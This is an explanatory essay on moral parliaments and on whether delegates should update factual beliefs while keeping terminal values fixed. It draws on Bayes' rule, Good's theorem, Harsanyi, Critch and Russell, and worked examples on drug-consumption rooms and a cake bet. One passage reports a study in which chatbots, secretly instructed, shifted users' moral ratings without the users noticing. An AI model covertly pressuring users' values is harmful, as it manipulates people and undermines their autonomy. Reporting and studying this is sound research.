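# Updating delegates on facts while holding their values fixed

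## Moral parliaments, delegates, and the difference between a belief and a terminal value

A moral parliament is a procedure for making a decision when the values that should guide it are in dispute. Imagined delegates, each representing one set of values, bargain and then vote on what to do. Philosophers devised the procedure for a single person who is unsure which moral theory is true, but it is easily extended to a committee or a whole population whose members care about different things. In either case, someone has to decide what the delegates believe about the facts. A delegate who backs a policy because it will reduce poverty relies on a belief about what reduces poverty, and that belief may be false. One proposal, facts-only updating, lets delegates correct such beliefs but not change their concern for the poor.

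### One person, several theories

The moral parliament was first proposed to help individuals decide what to do when they are unsure which moral theory is right. *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (Newberry and Ord, 2021) compares this with uncertainty about facts. You may be unsure whether it will rain, and so what to wear, or unsure whether it is wrong to eat meat, and so what to have for dinner. Decision theory has a standard way of handling factual uncertainty, but there is less agreement on how to handle moral uncertainty. If you act on the moral theory you find most likely, you ignore how much may be at stake according to the others. If you average over the theories, weighting each by its probability, you need a common scale on which to compare, for example, a broken prohibition with a lost pleasure. You also risk letting a theory you hardly believe determine your choices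 because its stakes are enormous.

Bostrom (2009), in *Moral uncertainty*, a blog post drawing on joint work with Ord, suggested making moral decisions by imagining a parliament. You give each moral theory delegates in proportion to your credence in it, meaning how probable you think it is. The delegates bargain and then vote, and you do what they decide. Suppose you have 10% credence in total utilitarianism, which aims at the greatest sum of happiness, and 90% in egoism. You would live mostly for yourself, but you might give part of your income to research on risks to humanity's survival, because the utilitarian delegates would trade away their influence on nearly everything else to get that.

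Under an ordinary majority vote, fifty-one delegates out of a hundred could pass whatever they liked and would have no reason to bargain with the rest. Bostrom therefore has the delegates believe that a lottery will decide the outcome, with each option's chance of winning equal to its share of the votes. Newberry and Ord call this proportional chances voting. Ten delegates then expect a one-in-ten chance of getting an outcome that the others may hate, so even a large majority has reason to offer them something. Delegates can trade votes across motions, propose new options, or agree to back a compromise. After they vote, however, the option with the most votes wins without a lottery, which spares the person the risk of drawing an option that almost no delegate supported.

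Newberry and Ord illustrate this with the example of Kira, who is choosing between pork pie, linguine with clams and lentil curry. She would enjoy the pie most and the curry least, and she divides her credence among four views.

| View | Delegates | Permissible dishes |
|---|---|---|
| Human Welfare: only human welfare matters | 40 | Pork pie |
| Vertebrate Welfare: pigs matter too, clams negligibly | 30 | Linguine |
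| Animal Welfare: all animals matter | 10 | Curry |
| No Pork: eating pork is always wrong | 20 | Linguine, curry |

If Kira followed the theory she thinks most likely, she would order the pie. If she picked the dish most likely to be permissible, she would order the linguine, which is permissible under views that together have 50% of her credence. In the parliament, sixty delegates strongly oppose the pie and ten strongly oppose the linguine, while nobody much minds the curry. Newberry and Ord think the bargaining would most plausibly end with the curry. They acknowledge that this is a judgment, because the example has too little structure to compute a result.

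The procedure has known defects. If three equally likely theories rank three options in different orders, pairwise votes can leave the parliament preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. Settling every decision of a lifetime in a single session would avoid this, but nobody could work through them all. Bostrom, in a follow-up comment reproduced in the online discussion *Polymath-style attack on the Parliamentary Model for moral uncertainty*, stipulated that delegates should not blackmail one another and admitted that the model had no rule for setting the agenda.

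Later writers have tried to replace the parliament with something more exact. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, drop the vote and borrow a formula from the mathematician John Nash. For each option, they take every theory's gain over what it would get if bargaining failed, raise that gain to the power of the theory's credence, and multiply the results. The option with the largest product wins. Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025), in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, regard the original parliament as still underdeveloped and picture a market instead. Each theory's representative starts with a share of the person's resources in proportion to the theory's credence and can spend it alone if there is no deal. The paper then uses Nash's simpler formula, which multiplies the gains from a deal without raising them to any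 power, so gains of 4 and 4 (product 16) beat gains of 2 and 6 (product 12).

### From theories to people

A moral parliament can represent people instead of theories with almost no change to the arithmetic. The seats then belong to principals, the persons or groups whose values the decision should reflect. A principal's share of the seats depends on how many people it contains, or on some other rule of fairness, rather than on how likely anyone thinks it is to be right. In a passage quoted by Kaczmarek and colleagues, the philosopher William MacAskill sees both problems, weighing theories and weighing people's values, as a search for the best compromise. Ord's *Moral Trade* describes bargains between real people with different moral views, who exchange goods or services so that each side thinks the world is better for it.

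Yudkowsky, in *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, applies the idea to humanity at large. Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) is the proposal that an extremely capable AI should do what people would want if they knew more, had considered more arguments and understood themselves better, to the extent that most of them would then agree. Yudkowsky uses Bostrom's model to explain why the result need not be a majority vote. A small group that cares intensely about one matter, such as protecting animals, could concentrate its limited influence there and prevail.

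But a voting rule that looks harmless when delegates represent one person's moral theories can be disastrous when they represent people. In *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV*, Cederborg (2023) pointed out that the pretended lottery gives bargaining power to delegates who sincerely want others to suffer. Yudkowsky accepts the objection and puts numbers on it. Suppose 1% of the population would like to create a hell for everybody else, and that this hell is 100 times as bad as heaven is good. If talks fail, the other delegates face at best a 99% chance of heaven, worth 0.99, and a 1% chance of hell, worth −1, for a total of −0.01. They would do better to hand over the entire future in return for a promise of no harm. Cederborg proposes disregarding any preference about a person unless it expresses concern for her well-being or she approves of counting it.

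### Means, ends and probabilities

Delegates' votes depend on what they believe as well as what they want. The essay *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values* illustrates the difference with a shopping trip. Someone wants chocolate and believes the supermarket has some, so they want to drive there, and so they want the car keys. Then they hear on the radio that an earthquake has destroyed all the chocolate in the shop, and they no longer want the keys. Eating chocolate is a *terminal value* here, something the shopper cares about for its own sake. Having the keys is an *instrumental value*, something the shopper cares about only because they believe it serves a terminal value. That the supermarket has chocolate is a *factual belief*, a belief about how things are, what causes what, or what will happen. People hold such beliefs with more or less confidence, which a probability can express.

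The shopper *updates* on hearing the radio, which means changing the probability of a belief in light of evidence. The standard method is Bayes' rule. You multiply the odds you gave the belief beforehand by how likely the evidence would be if the belief were true, divided by how likely it would be if the belief were false. Say the shopper was 90% sure of finding chocolate, which is odds of 9 to 1, and thinks such a report is a hundred times more likely if the chocolate is gone than if it is still on the shelf. The new odds are 9 to 100, or a probability of about 8%, but the shopper likes chocolate exactly as much as before.

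A friend who also likes chocolate might refuse to come along because he thinks the shop closes early on Sundays. Whether it does is a *crux*, a question whose answer would change a party's position in a dispute. If he refused because he can't stand chocolate, the opening hours would make no difference to him.

Beliefs and values come together in expected utility theory, the standard account of choice when the facts are uncertain. Call each way the world might turn out a state, s. Write p(s) for the probability that a delegate gives to that state, and u(a, s) for how good the result of option a would be in that state by the lights of the delegate's terminal values. The delegate's score for the option is

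EU(a) = Σₛ p(s) × u(a, s)

or in words, the sum over all the states of probability times utility. The delegate prefers whichever option scores highest.

In an example from Greaves and Cotton-Barratt, Alice must decide whether to pack waterproofs. To use invented numbers, suppose carrying them has a utility of −1 whatever the weather, while leaving them at home has a utility of 0 if it stays dry and −10 if it rains. At a 5% chance of rain, leaving them has an expected utility of −0.5, so she leaves them at home. If a new forecast raises the chance to 30%, the expected utility of leaving them falls to −3, and she packs them. She would also pack them at 5% if she came to dislike getting soaked four times as much, since 0.05 × −40 = −2. The forecast changes the probability p, and the stronger dislike changes the utility u. Either change is enough to reverse her decision, so someone who sees only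 the packed bag can't tell which one occurred.

Instrumental values have no term of their own in the formula. They depend on both p and u, so new evidence about the world can overturn them while u stays the same. Some philosophers doubt that anyone can separate real opinions so neatly into p and u. Some moral theories also don't fit the formula, such as those that rank options in cycles or judge them only by their worst possible outcome. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt concede that they do not know how to include these theories in their bargaining model.

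### What a delegate may learn

When the delegates represent moral theories that a single agent is uncertain between, their probabilities, p, cause little trouble. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt have every theory rank acts by expected value, using the agent's own uncertainty about the facts, so the delegates share one p and differ in their utilities, u.

Newberry and Ord pass over the matter. Like the other writers on moral uncertainty whom they discuss, they take the decision situation as given, probabilities included, and they picture the parliament appearing mid-session when such a situation arises. They do not say what a delegate believes about the world beyond that, or whether it may learn anything. The one belief they do assign to delegates outright is false, namely that a lottery will settle the vote. (A delegate who was free to learn would presumably find this out as well. So anyone who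 combines updating with the pretended lottery has to make an exception for it, or else hold the lottery for real.)

The omission matters in Kira's example. Thirty of her delegates treat the welfare of clams as negligible, but the example doesn't specify why. They might hold that a clam's suffering would not matter however much it suffered, which is a terminal value. Or they might care about all suffering equally and believe that clams feel almost nothing. In that case, how much clams feel is a crux, and a good study of the clam nervous system could move thirty votes from the linguine to the curry, giving the curry forty firm supporters instead of ten when bargaining starts. The label "Vertebrate Welfare" fits both possibilities, so a parliament that doesn't separate its delegates' beliefs from their values cannot distinguish them.

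When the delegates are real people, we can't assume they share the same p. Two voters may care equally about road deaths but give very different odds that a lower speed limit would prevent any. Two contributors to the *Polymath-style attack* discussion touched on this problem. One wondered whether a delegate's utilities should shift as it struck deals, to allow for a kind of persuasion. The other wanted to exclude persuasion, including unreliable statements by delegates about what they privately know of a bill's likely consequences. A delegate that shifts its utilities has changed what it wants, while one that believes a false statement has kept its values and is only misinformed.

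*From Delegates to Trustees* (2025) describes an old distinction in political theory between a delegate, who acts as a mouthpiece and does as the constituents would do, and a trustee, who follows his or her own understanding of the best action. Edmund Burke made the famous case for trustees in a speech to the electors of Bristol in 1774. Under facts-only updating, a representative acts as a mouthpiece on values and a trustee on facts. An example of Yudkowsky's shows how ordinary this combination is. A friend asks you to fetch orange juice from the refrigerator, you find only lemonade, and you bring that, because your friend would want it if they knew what was in there. You have corrected a belief on your friend's behalf and left their tastes alone. Yudkowsky's own proposal also depends on what people would want after hearing more arguments and coming to know themselves better, and either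 of those might change their tastes.

A parliament of people could therefore run on any of three rules. Under facts-only updating, delegates revise their factual beliefs, and the instrumental values that depend on them, but keep their terminal values fixed. Under bargaining on existing beliefs, each delegate adopts its principal's probabilities and values and negotiates without revising either. Under the third rule, delegates revise their factual beliefs and may also change their terminal values if argument or reflection would have led their principals to do the same.

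## The case for updating delegates on facts alone

It helps to write facts-only updating down as a procedure before weighing the case for it. No single author has laid out the whole of it. Its parts come from decision theory, welfare economics and work on how machines should treat human preferences. Put together, they give five steps:

1. Fix each delegate's utility function, u, to match its principal's terminal values.
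2. Pool the evidence, so that every delegate has seen whatever any of them has seen.
3. Update each delegate's probabilities, p, on that evidence.
4. Recompute each delegate's expected utilities, and with them its instrumental values.
5. Let the delegates bargain and vote.

Step 3 doesn't specify whether the delegates must end up with the same probabilities. Two people who read the same study can reach different ones, because Bayes' rule multiplies the odds they started with, and those may differ. In a *shared-evidence* version of the procedure, each delegate starts from its principal's probabilities and updates on the same evidence, so the delegates may still disagree about the facts. In a *common-probability* version, every delegate enters the bargaining with the same p, which may come from averaging their opinions, a panel of experts or some other rule.

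Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, studies a situation much like the end of step 3 in the shared-evidence version. Two players want to build a machine that will act for both of them. Critch assumes that each player knows the other's current beliefs and does not want to revise their own any further in response. Any remaining disagreement will therefore persist, and the machine has to judge how well an action serves each player by that player's own beliefs.

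### A vote on drug-consumption rooms

Supervised drug-consumption rooms are places where people take illegal drugs with trained staff at hand in case of an overdose. Suppose a city has to decide whether to open some. To keep the arithmetic short, assume the rooms will either cut deaths or draw in new users, but not both. All the numbers here are invented.

Delegate L gives the rooms +10 if they cut deaths and −5 if they draw in new users, with 0 for opening none. Delegate K's principal cares about deaths and new users exactly as much as L's does, but also objects to officials tolerating drug use, whatever comes of it. That objection takes 6 off either outcome, so K gives the rooms +4 or −11. If p is the probability that the rooms cut deaths, the two scores are

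L: 10p − 5(1 − p) = 15p − 5

K: 4p − 11(1 − p) = 15p − 11

L wants the rooms whenever p is above 1/3. K wants them whenever p is above 11/15, or about 73%.

| Case | L's p | K's p | L's score | K's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before updating | 0.8 | 0.3 | +7 | −6.5 |
| Common probability of 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | +8.5 | +2.5 |
| The same, but K subtracts 12 | 0.9 | 0.9 | +8.5 | −3.5 |
| Both start out optimistic | 0.8 | 0.8 | +7 | +1 |
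| Both then see discouraging evidence | 0.6 | 0.6 | +4 | −2 |

The delegates are far apart before updating, but once they share a probability of 0.9, they both vote for the rooms. K minds official toleration as much as ever and thinks the lives saved are worth it. Their disagreement on this vote therefore came entirely from their different beliefs, though their values also differ and anyone who knew of K's moral objection would probably have blamed it.

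If K's objection were doubled to 12, K's score would be 15p − 17. That is −2 even when the rooms are certain to cut deaths, so no study could win K over. The delegates could still make a deal. At p = 0.9, L gains 8.5 from the rooms and K loses 3.5, each on its own scale. A concession on some other vote that raises K's score by more than 3.5 and lowers L's by less than 8.5 would leave both better off.

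Evidence can also end an agreement. If both delegates start at 0.8 and K's objection is back at 6, both vote for the rooms, though K only just. Then a trial disappoints and both drop to 0.6, which turns K against the rooms while L still favours them. Neither has reasoned badly. Their values differed from the start, but they voted the same way while both were more optimistic. Updating can therefore remove a disagreement, leave it unchanged or create one, depending on where the new estimate falls relative to each delegate's threshold.

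Those rows give both delegates the same p. In the shared-evidence version, L starts at 0.8 and K at 0.3, and the result depends on how strong the evidence is. A pilot study might, for example, report success nine times out of ten if rooms cut deaths and one time in ten if they don't. A reported success would then multiply each delegate's odds by nine. L would go from 4 to 1 up to 36 to 1, or 97%, and K from 3 to 7 up to 27 to 7, or 79%, so both would vote yes. A reported failure would take L down to 31% and K to 5%, so both would vote no. The delegates would vote the same way after either result, even though they would still disagree about how likely the rooms are to cut deaths.

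A pilot that is right only eight times in ten would not change either delegate's position. Success would raise K's estimate to 63%, still below K's threshold, and failure would lower L's to 50%, still above L's threshold. All this assumes that the delegates agree on how reliable the pilot is. If K suspects the researchers of wanting a particular answer, K will give a success less weight than L does, and pooling the evidence will achieve less.

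### A principal wants results

Updating delegates on facts may not bring agreement, so the case for it has to rest on what it does for each principal. The simplest argument is that a principal supports a policy for the sake of certain results, and whether the policy will bring those results is a question of fact. A delegate who backs the policy on a false belief will tend to deliver something other than what the principal wanted. So a delegate who serves its principal will correct the belief before backing the policy.

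In *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods*, the economist Harsanyi gives a reason to accept the first premise. He argues that people want to really have money, success, love and respect, and don't want to live in a fool's paradise, even if it would feel the same from the inside. By the same reasoning, K's principal wants fewer people to die, and a comforting belief that fewer are dying is no substitute.

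Harsanyi separates a person's actual preferences from their *informed preferences*, the ones they would have if they knew everything relevant and made full use of that knowledge. For example, Ron has severe pneumonia, and medicine A is the best treatment. He asks for medicine B because he thinks it is the best, though it would do next to nothing for him. His actual preference is for B, but his informed preference is for A. Harsanyi holds that ethics and welfare economics should go by informed preferences. Yudkowsky (2004) gives a simpler example in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*. Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A because he guesses that the diamond is there, but it is in box B. Coherent extrapolated volition as a whole requires more than correcting facts, but in this example correcting one fact is enough for Fred to ask for box B, and he wants the diamond throughout.

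Ron and Fred are easy cases because somebody knows the answer, whereas nobody knows whether the drug-consumption rooms will work. For questions about the future, Harsanyi uses a list of likely scenarios with reasonable probabilities, based on the best information available. This points towards a common probability, since K's 0.3 might not count as reasonable. But by itself, the argument from results only gives K's principal a reason to want the evidence taken into account. Showing that the principal should also want K to give up 0.3 for somebody else's 0.9 requires a further premise, that the common probability is more trustworthy than the principal's own. Ron would probably accept that about his doctor, but a voter who thinks the experts on drug policy have already picked a side might not accept it about them.

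One could also dispute the first premise, since some people want their own judgment followed, mistakes included. Yudkowsky says one possible response to Fred's request is to let him make his own mistake, so that he chooses more carefully next time. He also warns that people are unreliable judges of what their friends would want and much too inclined to interfere for their friends' own good. Between humans, he would stop at the point where the friend would no longer readily agree. If Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, his choice stands. A parliament could adopt this rule and correct only the beliefs that the principal would give up if shown the evidence. If a principal would rather be represented with their errors intact, that wish is a sort of terminal value, and step 1 can record it.

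The utility function in step 1 also has to attach to qualities a person values for their own sake, such as fine playing or fewer deaths, rather than to named options. Harsanyi imagines someone who prefers concert A to concert B, partly for the music and partly because friends may be there. Whether the friends will turn up is a factual matter, but so is how well the music at A will compare with the music at B. The facts therefore determine how far an option has even the qualities the person values for their own sake. If step 1 recorded "no consumption rooms" as something K's principal wants for its own sake, no evidence could change that preference, and the later steps would have nothing to update.

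### Free evidence

The other argument for updating is mathematical and doesn't depend on anyone knowing the truth. It began as a puzzle about betting, which Torsell (2024) recounts in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*. In 1957 the philosopher A. J. Ayer imagined someone thinking of backing a horse called Eclipse. Eclipse has one probability of winning given only that the champion jockey will ride, and another given that and much other relevant information. If probability is a logical relation between statements, as some philosophers held, both figures are correct. Yet everyone would rather bet using the one based on more information, and Ayer asked what justified this.

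The statistician I. J. Good answered in 1967. He proved that a decision maker with coherent preferences never does worse, in expectation, by looking at free evidence before choosing. The proof is short. Suppose the evidence will consist of one of several findings, e, and write p(s, e) for the probability that the state of the world is s and the finding is e. A delegate who chooses now has to pick one option, a, to cover every finding. The best it can expect is

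maxₐ Σₑ Σₛ p(s, e) × u(a, s)

This is the ordinary maximum of expected utility, since adding up p(s, e) over all the findings gives p(s). A delegate who waits can pick the best option for each finding separately. Finding e comes up with probability p(e), and the delegate then gives each state the probability p(s | e), as Bayes' rule requires. Multiply the two and the result is p(s, e) again. So the value of waiting, judged beforehand, is

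Σₑ maxₐ Σₛ p(s, e) × u(a, s)

The only change is that "max" now comes after the sum over findings. Choosing the best option separately for each finding gives a total at least as high as choosing one option for all of them, and the total is higher unless one option is best for every finding. In *Don't Look Now*, Ahmed and Salow compare this to tax policy. A government that can choose the best tax regime for each American state will do at least as well in total income as one that must impose a single regime on the whole country.

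The pilot study raises L's expected value from 7 to 7.1 and K's from 0 to 0.31. Without it, L would open the rooms and K would refuse. With it, each would say yes only after a reported success, so L expects 0.72 × 10 − 0.02 × 5 = 7.1 and K expects 0.27 × 4 − 0.07 × 11 = 0.31. Each would therefore want the pilot if the decision were theirs alone. The pilot that is right eight times in ten gains neither of them anything, because neither would change their decision in response to it.

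Each delegate also expects the better pilot to move the other toward their own view. L thinks a success is likely and expects K's p to rise from 0.3 to an average of 0.60. K thinks a failure is likely and expects L's p to fall from 0.8 to an average of 0.53. Neither expects their own p to change on average, since a delegate who foresaw such a change should have made it already. The delegates may therefore find it easier to agree to pool evidence before the results are in than afterwards.

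Others found the proof before Good. Torsell credits earlier works including an unpublished note by the Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey, a neglected 1931 paper by the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson and a 1954 book by the statistician L. J. Savage. In *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics*, Graves extends the result to evidence that the decision maker is not certain of. This matters for policy because policy evidence is seldom certain.

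The guarantee holds only under three conditions. Gathering the evidence must take no money or time and must not mean missing other opportunities. It must also not affect anything that determines how well the options turn out. And the delegate must update by Bayes' rule on exactly what it learns. Even then, the gain is only in expectation, and a particular tip on a horse may mislead.

Ahmed and Salow think the conditions can fail in ordinary circumstances. In one example, an unmarked clock face has a single hand that can point in any of sixty directions, numbered 0 to 59. You can see where it points only to within one place either side. For 60 cents each, you may buy a bet that the number is odd or a bet that it is even, and a winning bet pays a dollar. Without looking, you would buy neither. If the hand is at 53, a glance leaves you with 52, 53 and 54. Two of those are even, so you buy "even"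 and lose. Likewise, whenever the number is even, you buy "odd" and lose. You could work this out in advance, and you would do better not to look. The example depends on a contested claim, that you can receive evidence without being able to tell exactly what evidence you received.

A more common difficulty is that real principals seldom have sharp probabilities. Someone might put the rooms' chances between a fifth and a half and refuse to be more exact. *Can free evidence be bad?* shows that Good's theorem does not extend to people with imprecise beliefs, given the plausible existing theories of how they should decide. Such a principal is not clearly making a mistake by refusing free evidence.

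Within its limits, the theorem supports the shared-evidence version. It evaluates the delegate's prospects using the delegate's own starting probabilities and gives no reason to replace them. Judged by K's own probability of 0.3, a rule that gave K a common probability of 0.9, and so led K to vote for the rooms, would leave K's principal 6.5 points worse off than opening none. K could accept the common figure only by treating the other delegates' opinions as evidence in themselves. The theorem also applies to delegates who decide alone, and information that helps each of them individually can spoil a bargain between them.

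### Values that nobody can argue away

Holding the utility function u fixed prevents a delegate from being argued out of its principal's values. Suppose somebody persuades K's delegate to stop minding official toleration. At p = 0.6 the delegate now scores the rooms at +4, as L does, and votes for them. K still minds and scores them at −2. The delegate has reasoned without error but voted for something its principal opposes. Fixing u is worthwhile if arguments can change what people value without showing them that they were wrong about anything.

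*Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) offers some evidence that chatbots can shift people's values. Fifty-three young adults in Hong Kong rated how immoral various acts were on a nine-point scale, including a manager promoting a relative who performed badly. Each participant then discussed four of the cases with a chatbot secretly instructed to push their ratings towards the other end of the scale, and four with a chatbot that avoided moral questions. Where the first chatbot argued for strictness, the average rating rose from 3.2 to 4.4, and was 4.7 two weeks later. Where it argued for leniency, the average fell from 7.5 to 7.0, and then to 6.8. Ratings of the other four cases hardly changed. Participants found the two chatbots equally convincing, which suggests that they hadn't noticed the pressure.

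One reason for caution is that the chatbot always pushed high ratings down and low ratings up, and extreme answers tend to drift the same way when people answer a second time. The comparison cases started near the middle of the scale, where there was less room for drift. Teng and colleagues report further analyses that rule this explanation out. A harder problem is that the experiment didn't separate changes in values from changes in factual beliefs. Someone may judge the manager less harshly because they care less about fairness, or because the chatbot has persuaded them that the promotion did little damage. Participants' views on how severely to punish the wrongdoer moved less, and less consistently, which is a little surprising if their basic values had shifted.

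The difference matters for a facts-only delegate because fixed values protect the principal only against persuasion that changes u. An opponent can leave u alone and feed the delegate false facts, and K will vote for the rooms at 0.9 whether that figure comes from fraud or from honest evidence. The procedure therefore needs a rule about the quality of the delegate's beliefs.

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, propose one for AI systems that influence their users. They model a person's beliefs and preferences as separate quantities, both of which can change as the person deals with the system. Their *epistemic integrity* condition covers every belief that helps to form the person's preferences. If b is such a belief at one moment and b′ is the same belief at the next, a system's way of acting is admissible only if

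expected error of b′ ≤ error of b

Where good evidence exists, the system may go further and reduce the error. For forecasts, Kanwal and Tran suggest measures such as the Brier score, which squares the gap between the forecast probability and the outcome. If the rooms do cut deaths, K's forecast of 0.3 scores 0.49 (0.7²), while a forecast of 0.9 scores 0.01. Kanwal and Tran apply the condition only to factual error, not to moral disagreement. K's low estimate of the rooms' chances might therefore need correcting, but the six points for official toleration would not.

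Kanwal and Tran make the same division between beliefs and preferences as facts-only updating, but less strictly and for a different purpose. Their condition on beliefs forbids making them worse but doesn't require anyone to improve them. They also expect preferences to change as people use these systems, and a separate condition limits how far and how fast a system may shift them. They acknowledge that judgments about what counts as a factual error can be uncertain. On the evening of the vote, nobody can compute K's Brier score, because nobody yet knows what the rooms will do. Somebody has to decide which evidence sets the standard, and that gives them considerable power over the delegates.

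Fixing values also has a drawback. Harsanyi points out that means often turn into ends. An engineering student takes up mathematics because engineers need it and comes to love it for itself. This is usually harmless, but he thinks it can also lead people to make money or status the centre of their lives, against their own informed preferences. Something similar may have happened to K's principal, who perhaps first opposed official toleration because they believed it would spread addiction, and over the years came to find it objectionable in itself. If so, the six points originally came from a prediction. The evidence may have refuted that prediction long ago, but a delegate whose terminal values are fixed will still subtract the six points.

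## The case for letting each delegate bargain on its own beliefs

In the common-probability version of facts-only updating, K may have to vote on drug-consumption rooms as though they had a 90% chance of cutting deaths, even though K's principal puts the chance at 30%. The rival rule has each delegate bargain with its principal's own probabilities. The shared figure may well be closer to the truth, but people who disagree about the facts can often make deals that each expects to gain from, and requiring them to use the same probabilities eliminates those deals.

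### Harsanyi's theorem

Suppose Alice and Bob buy a robot to act for both of them. They have to choose its policy, meaning a complete plan of what it will do after each thing it might observe. A policy is *Pareto-optimal* if no other policy would be better for one of them without being worse for the other. Harsanyi proved that if the two share the same beliefs, a Pareto-optimal policy maximises a weighted sum of their utilities,

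v × Alice's utility + w × Bob's utility

where the weights v and w stay the same whatever happens.

A chart with a dot for every policy shows why. Each dot is further right the more value Alice expects from the policy, and higher the more Bob expects. Since the robot can choose between policies by lottery, the dots fill a solid shape with straight edges. The Pareto-optimal policies lie along its upper-right edge, where one person can expect more only if the other expects less. Every point on that edge is as far as the shape extends in some direction, and that direction gives the weights.

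Alice and Bob have to bargain over the weights, because the theorem doesn't determine what they should be. Giving Alice everything, with weights of 1 and 0, is also Pareto-optimal, but as Critch points out, two nations would be unlikely to agree to a machine that served only one of them. Alice and Bob will each want at least as much as they could get without a deal.

### A bet on a cake

*Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) shows that fixed weights no longer work when the principals' beliefs differ. In the paper's setup, each principal has its own model of the robot's task, which covers the states the world might be in, how likely each action is to change one state into another, how likely each observation is in each state, and how much the principal values each possible history. The principals need to agree only on what the robot can do, what it might observe and how many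 steps the task has. Each knows what the other believes, and the robot forgets nothing.

They illustrate this with a cake. The robot can give all of it to Alice, give all of it to Bob, or cut it in half. Each gets a utility of 30 from a whole cake, 20 from half and 0 from none. Neither cares what colour the cake is, but Alice is 90% sure it will be red and Bob is 90% sure it will be green. Alice and Bob must choose the robot's policy before they see the cake.

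An even split gives each of them 20. They could also agree that Alice gets the whole cake if it is red and Bob gets it if it is green. Each then expects 0.9 × 30 = 27. Both prefer this to the even split, and it amounts to a bet on the cake's color, which neither would otherwise care about.

No robot with fixed weights can carry out this bet. Suppose Alice's utility has weight r and Bob's has 1 − r. Once the robot sees the cake, giving it all to Alice scores 30r, giving it all to Bob scores 30(1 − r), and halving it scores 20. If r is below 1/3, Bob gets every cake, and if r is above 2/3, Alice does. In between, the robot halves every cake. The colour makes no difference to these scores. At exactly 1/3, the robot is indifferent between halving the cake and giving it to Bob, so it could use the colour to break the tie, but Alice would still never get more than half. Critch and Russell conclude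 that every fixed weighting leaves at least one of the two worse off than the bet would, by that person's own estimate.

### Influence follows prediction

The remedy comes from writing out what a policy is worth before anyone sees the cake. Let p(c) be Alice's probability that the cake has colour c, and q(c) Bob's. Let A(c) and B(c) be how good the robot's choice on seeing that colour is for each of them. The weighted sum of what they expect is

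Σ over colours of [v × p(c) × A(c) + w × q(c) × B(c)]

The robot can choose separately for each colour, so it maximises the expression in brackets each time. After the robot sees colour c, Alice's weight is therefore v × p(c) and Bob's is w × q(c). Each weight is the principal's starting weight multiplied by the probability that principal gave to c.

If Alice and Bob start with equal weights and the cake is red, the new weights are in the ratio 0.9 to 0.1. Giving Alice the whole cake scores 0.9 × 30 = 27, halving it scores 20 and giving it to Bob scores 3, so Alice gets it. If they had been only 60% sure of their opposite guesses, the weights after seeing a red cake would be 0.6 and 0.4. Giving Alice the cake would then score 18, so the robot would halve it for a score of 20. This matches what they would have wanted beforehand, since a bet at 60% is worth only 18 to each of them.

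Critch and Russell prove the same for tasks with any finite number of steps and for more than two principals. A policy is Pareto-optimal exactly when, for some choice of starting weights, the robot at every step judges how well an action serves each principal by that principal's own beliefs, updated on the robot's observations, and multiplies each principal's starting weight by the probability that principal's original beliefs assigned to those observations. If the principals started with the same beliefs, every weight is multiplied by the same number, so the ratios between weights never change, and Harsanyi's theorem follows as a special case.

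Alice's and Bob's influence changes according to Bayes' rule, as beliefs normally would. Critch explains the resemblance with an imaginary weighted coin. If it lands one way, the world works as Alice thinks and her utilities are the right ones to pursue. If it lands the other way, the same is true for Bob. The best policy for a single decision maker who couldn't see how the coin fell would be Pareto-optimal for Alice and Bob, and each observation would change the odds on the coin. Because the coin is imaginary, facts about cakes aren't actually evidence about whose values are correct, and neither Alice's nor Bob's values change. Critch suggests that something similar may lie behind the common feeling that observing the world can answer moral questions. Someone torn between several outlooks who gives more weight to whichever has predicted events best might experience the shift as a moral discovery.

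### What a shared probability would cost

Imposing a shared probability makes the bet impossible. Whether the robot's designers set the chance of red at 50% or 90%, the colour can no longer change the ratio of the weights, so a robot that starts with equal weights will halve every cake. Alice and Bob each believe they have lost 7 as a result.

Critch and Russell consider two nations deciding whether to own a powerful AI system jointly. If neither likes the terms, they may refuse to share and hurry to build rival systems, leaving less time to make them safe. A policy that reflects each side's own beliefs looks better to both, so they are more likely to agree to it.

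The bet also removes the need for an arbiter to set the shared figure. Alice and Bob only have to agree on how to tell red from green when the cake arrives. (Many disputes about policy lack such a test, and then the weights stay where they are, though the robot still judges each principal's interests by that principal's own beliefs.)

The theorem covers only what Critch and Russell call a "persistent disagreement", one that the robot can't mediate and that remains when each principal knows the other's beliefs, so it isn't an argument for keeping principals ignorant. If Bob had seen the baker mixing green icing, Alice ought to want to know. Critch suggests she might even accept a smaller weight in return for Bob's information, but leaves open how they would agree on how much smaller it should be. Principals might also lie about their beliefs to get better terms, and nothing in the theorem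 prevents this.

The theorem therefore doesn't cover a delegate that adopts its principal's first opinion and refuses to discuss it, or one whose opponents are hiding information. It supports letting delegates bargain on their own beliefs when they have heard the other side's evidence and still disagree, as in the shared-evidence version of facts-only updating. But in that version the delegates update before they bargain, while Alice and Bob had to agree on their bet before they saw the cake.

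### When learning comes too early

Learning the facts before bargaining can prevent a deal even between people who agree about the odds. Suppose a fair coin will decide who owns the whole cake, and Alice and Bob value cake as before. Each expects 0.5 × 30 = 15 from the coin. If they agree before the flip to halve the cake however it lands, each gets 20. If they see the result before they negotiate, the winner already has 30 and won't give up half. Seeing the result first therefore lowers each person's expected value by 5, even though the information is accurate and free.

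Good's theorem doesn't rule out this loss, because it covers only people who decide alone. When Alice learns from the evidence, Bob also learns whether he still needs a deal. They lose out only if they prefer half a cake to an even chance of a whole one. If half were worth only 15 to them, the coin would not leave them worse off.

Information that arrives before people trade can destroy their chance to insure, which economists call the Hirshleifer effect. *The Private and Social Value of Information* (Hirshleifer, 1971) describes people who hold claims to corn that depend on the weather. Someone whose corn will grow only in good weather can insure by selling part of that claim to buy corn for bad weather. If a forecaster announces the weather before the market opens, claims for the other weather become worthless and it is too late to insure. Hirshleifer concluded that risk-averse people would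 pay a knowledgeable outsider to keep quiet until they had traded.

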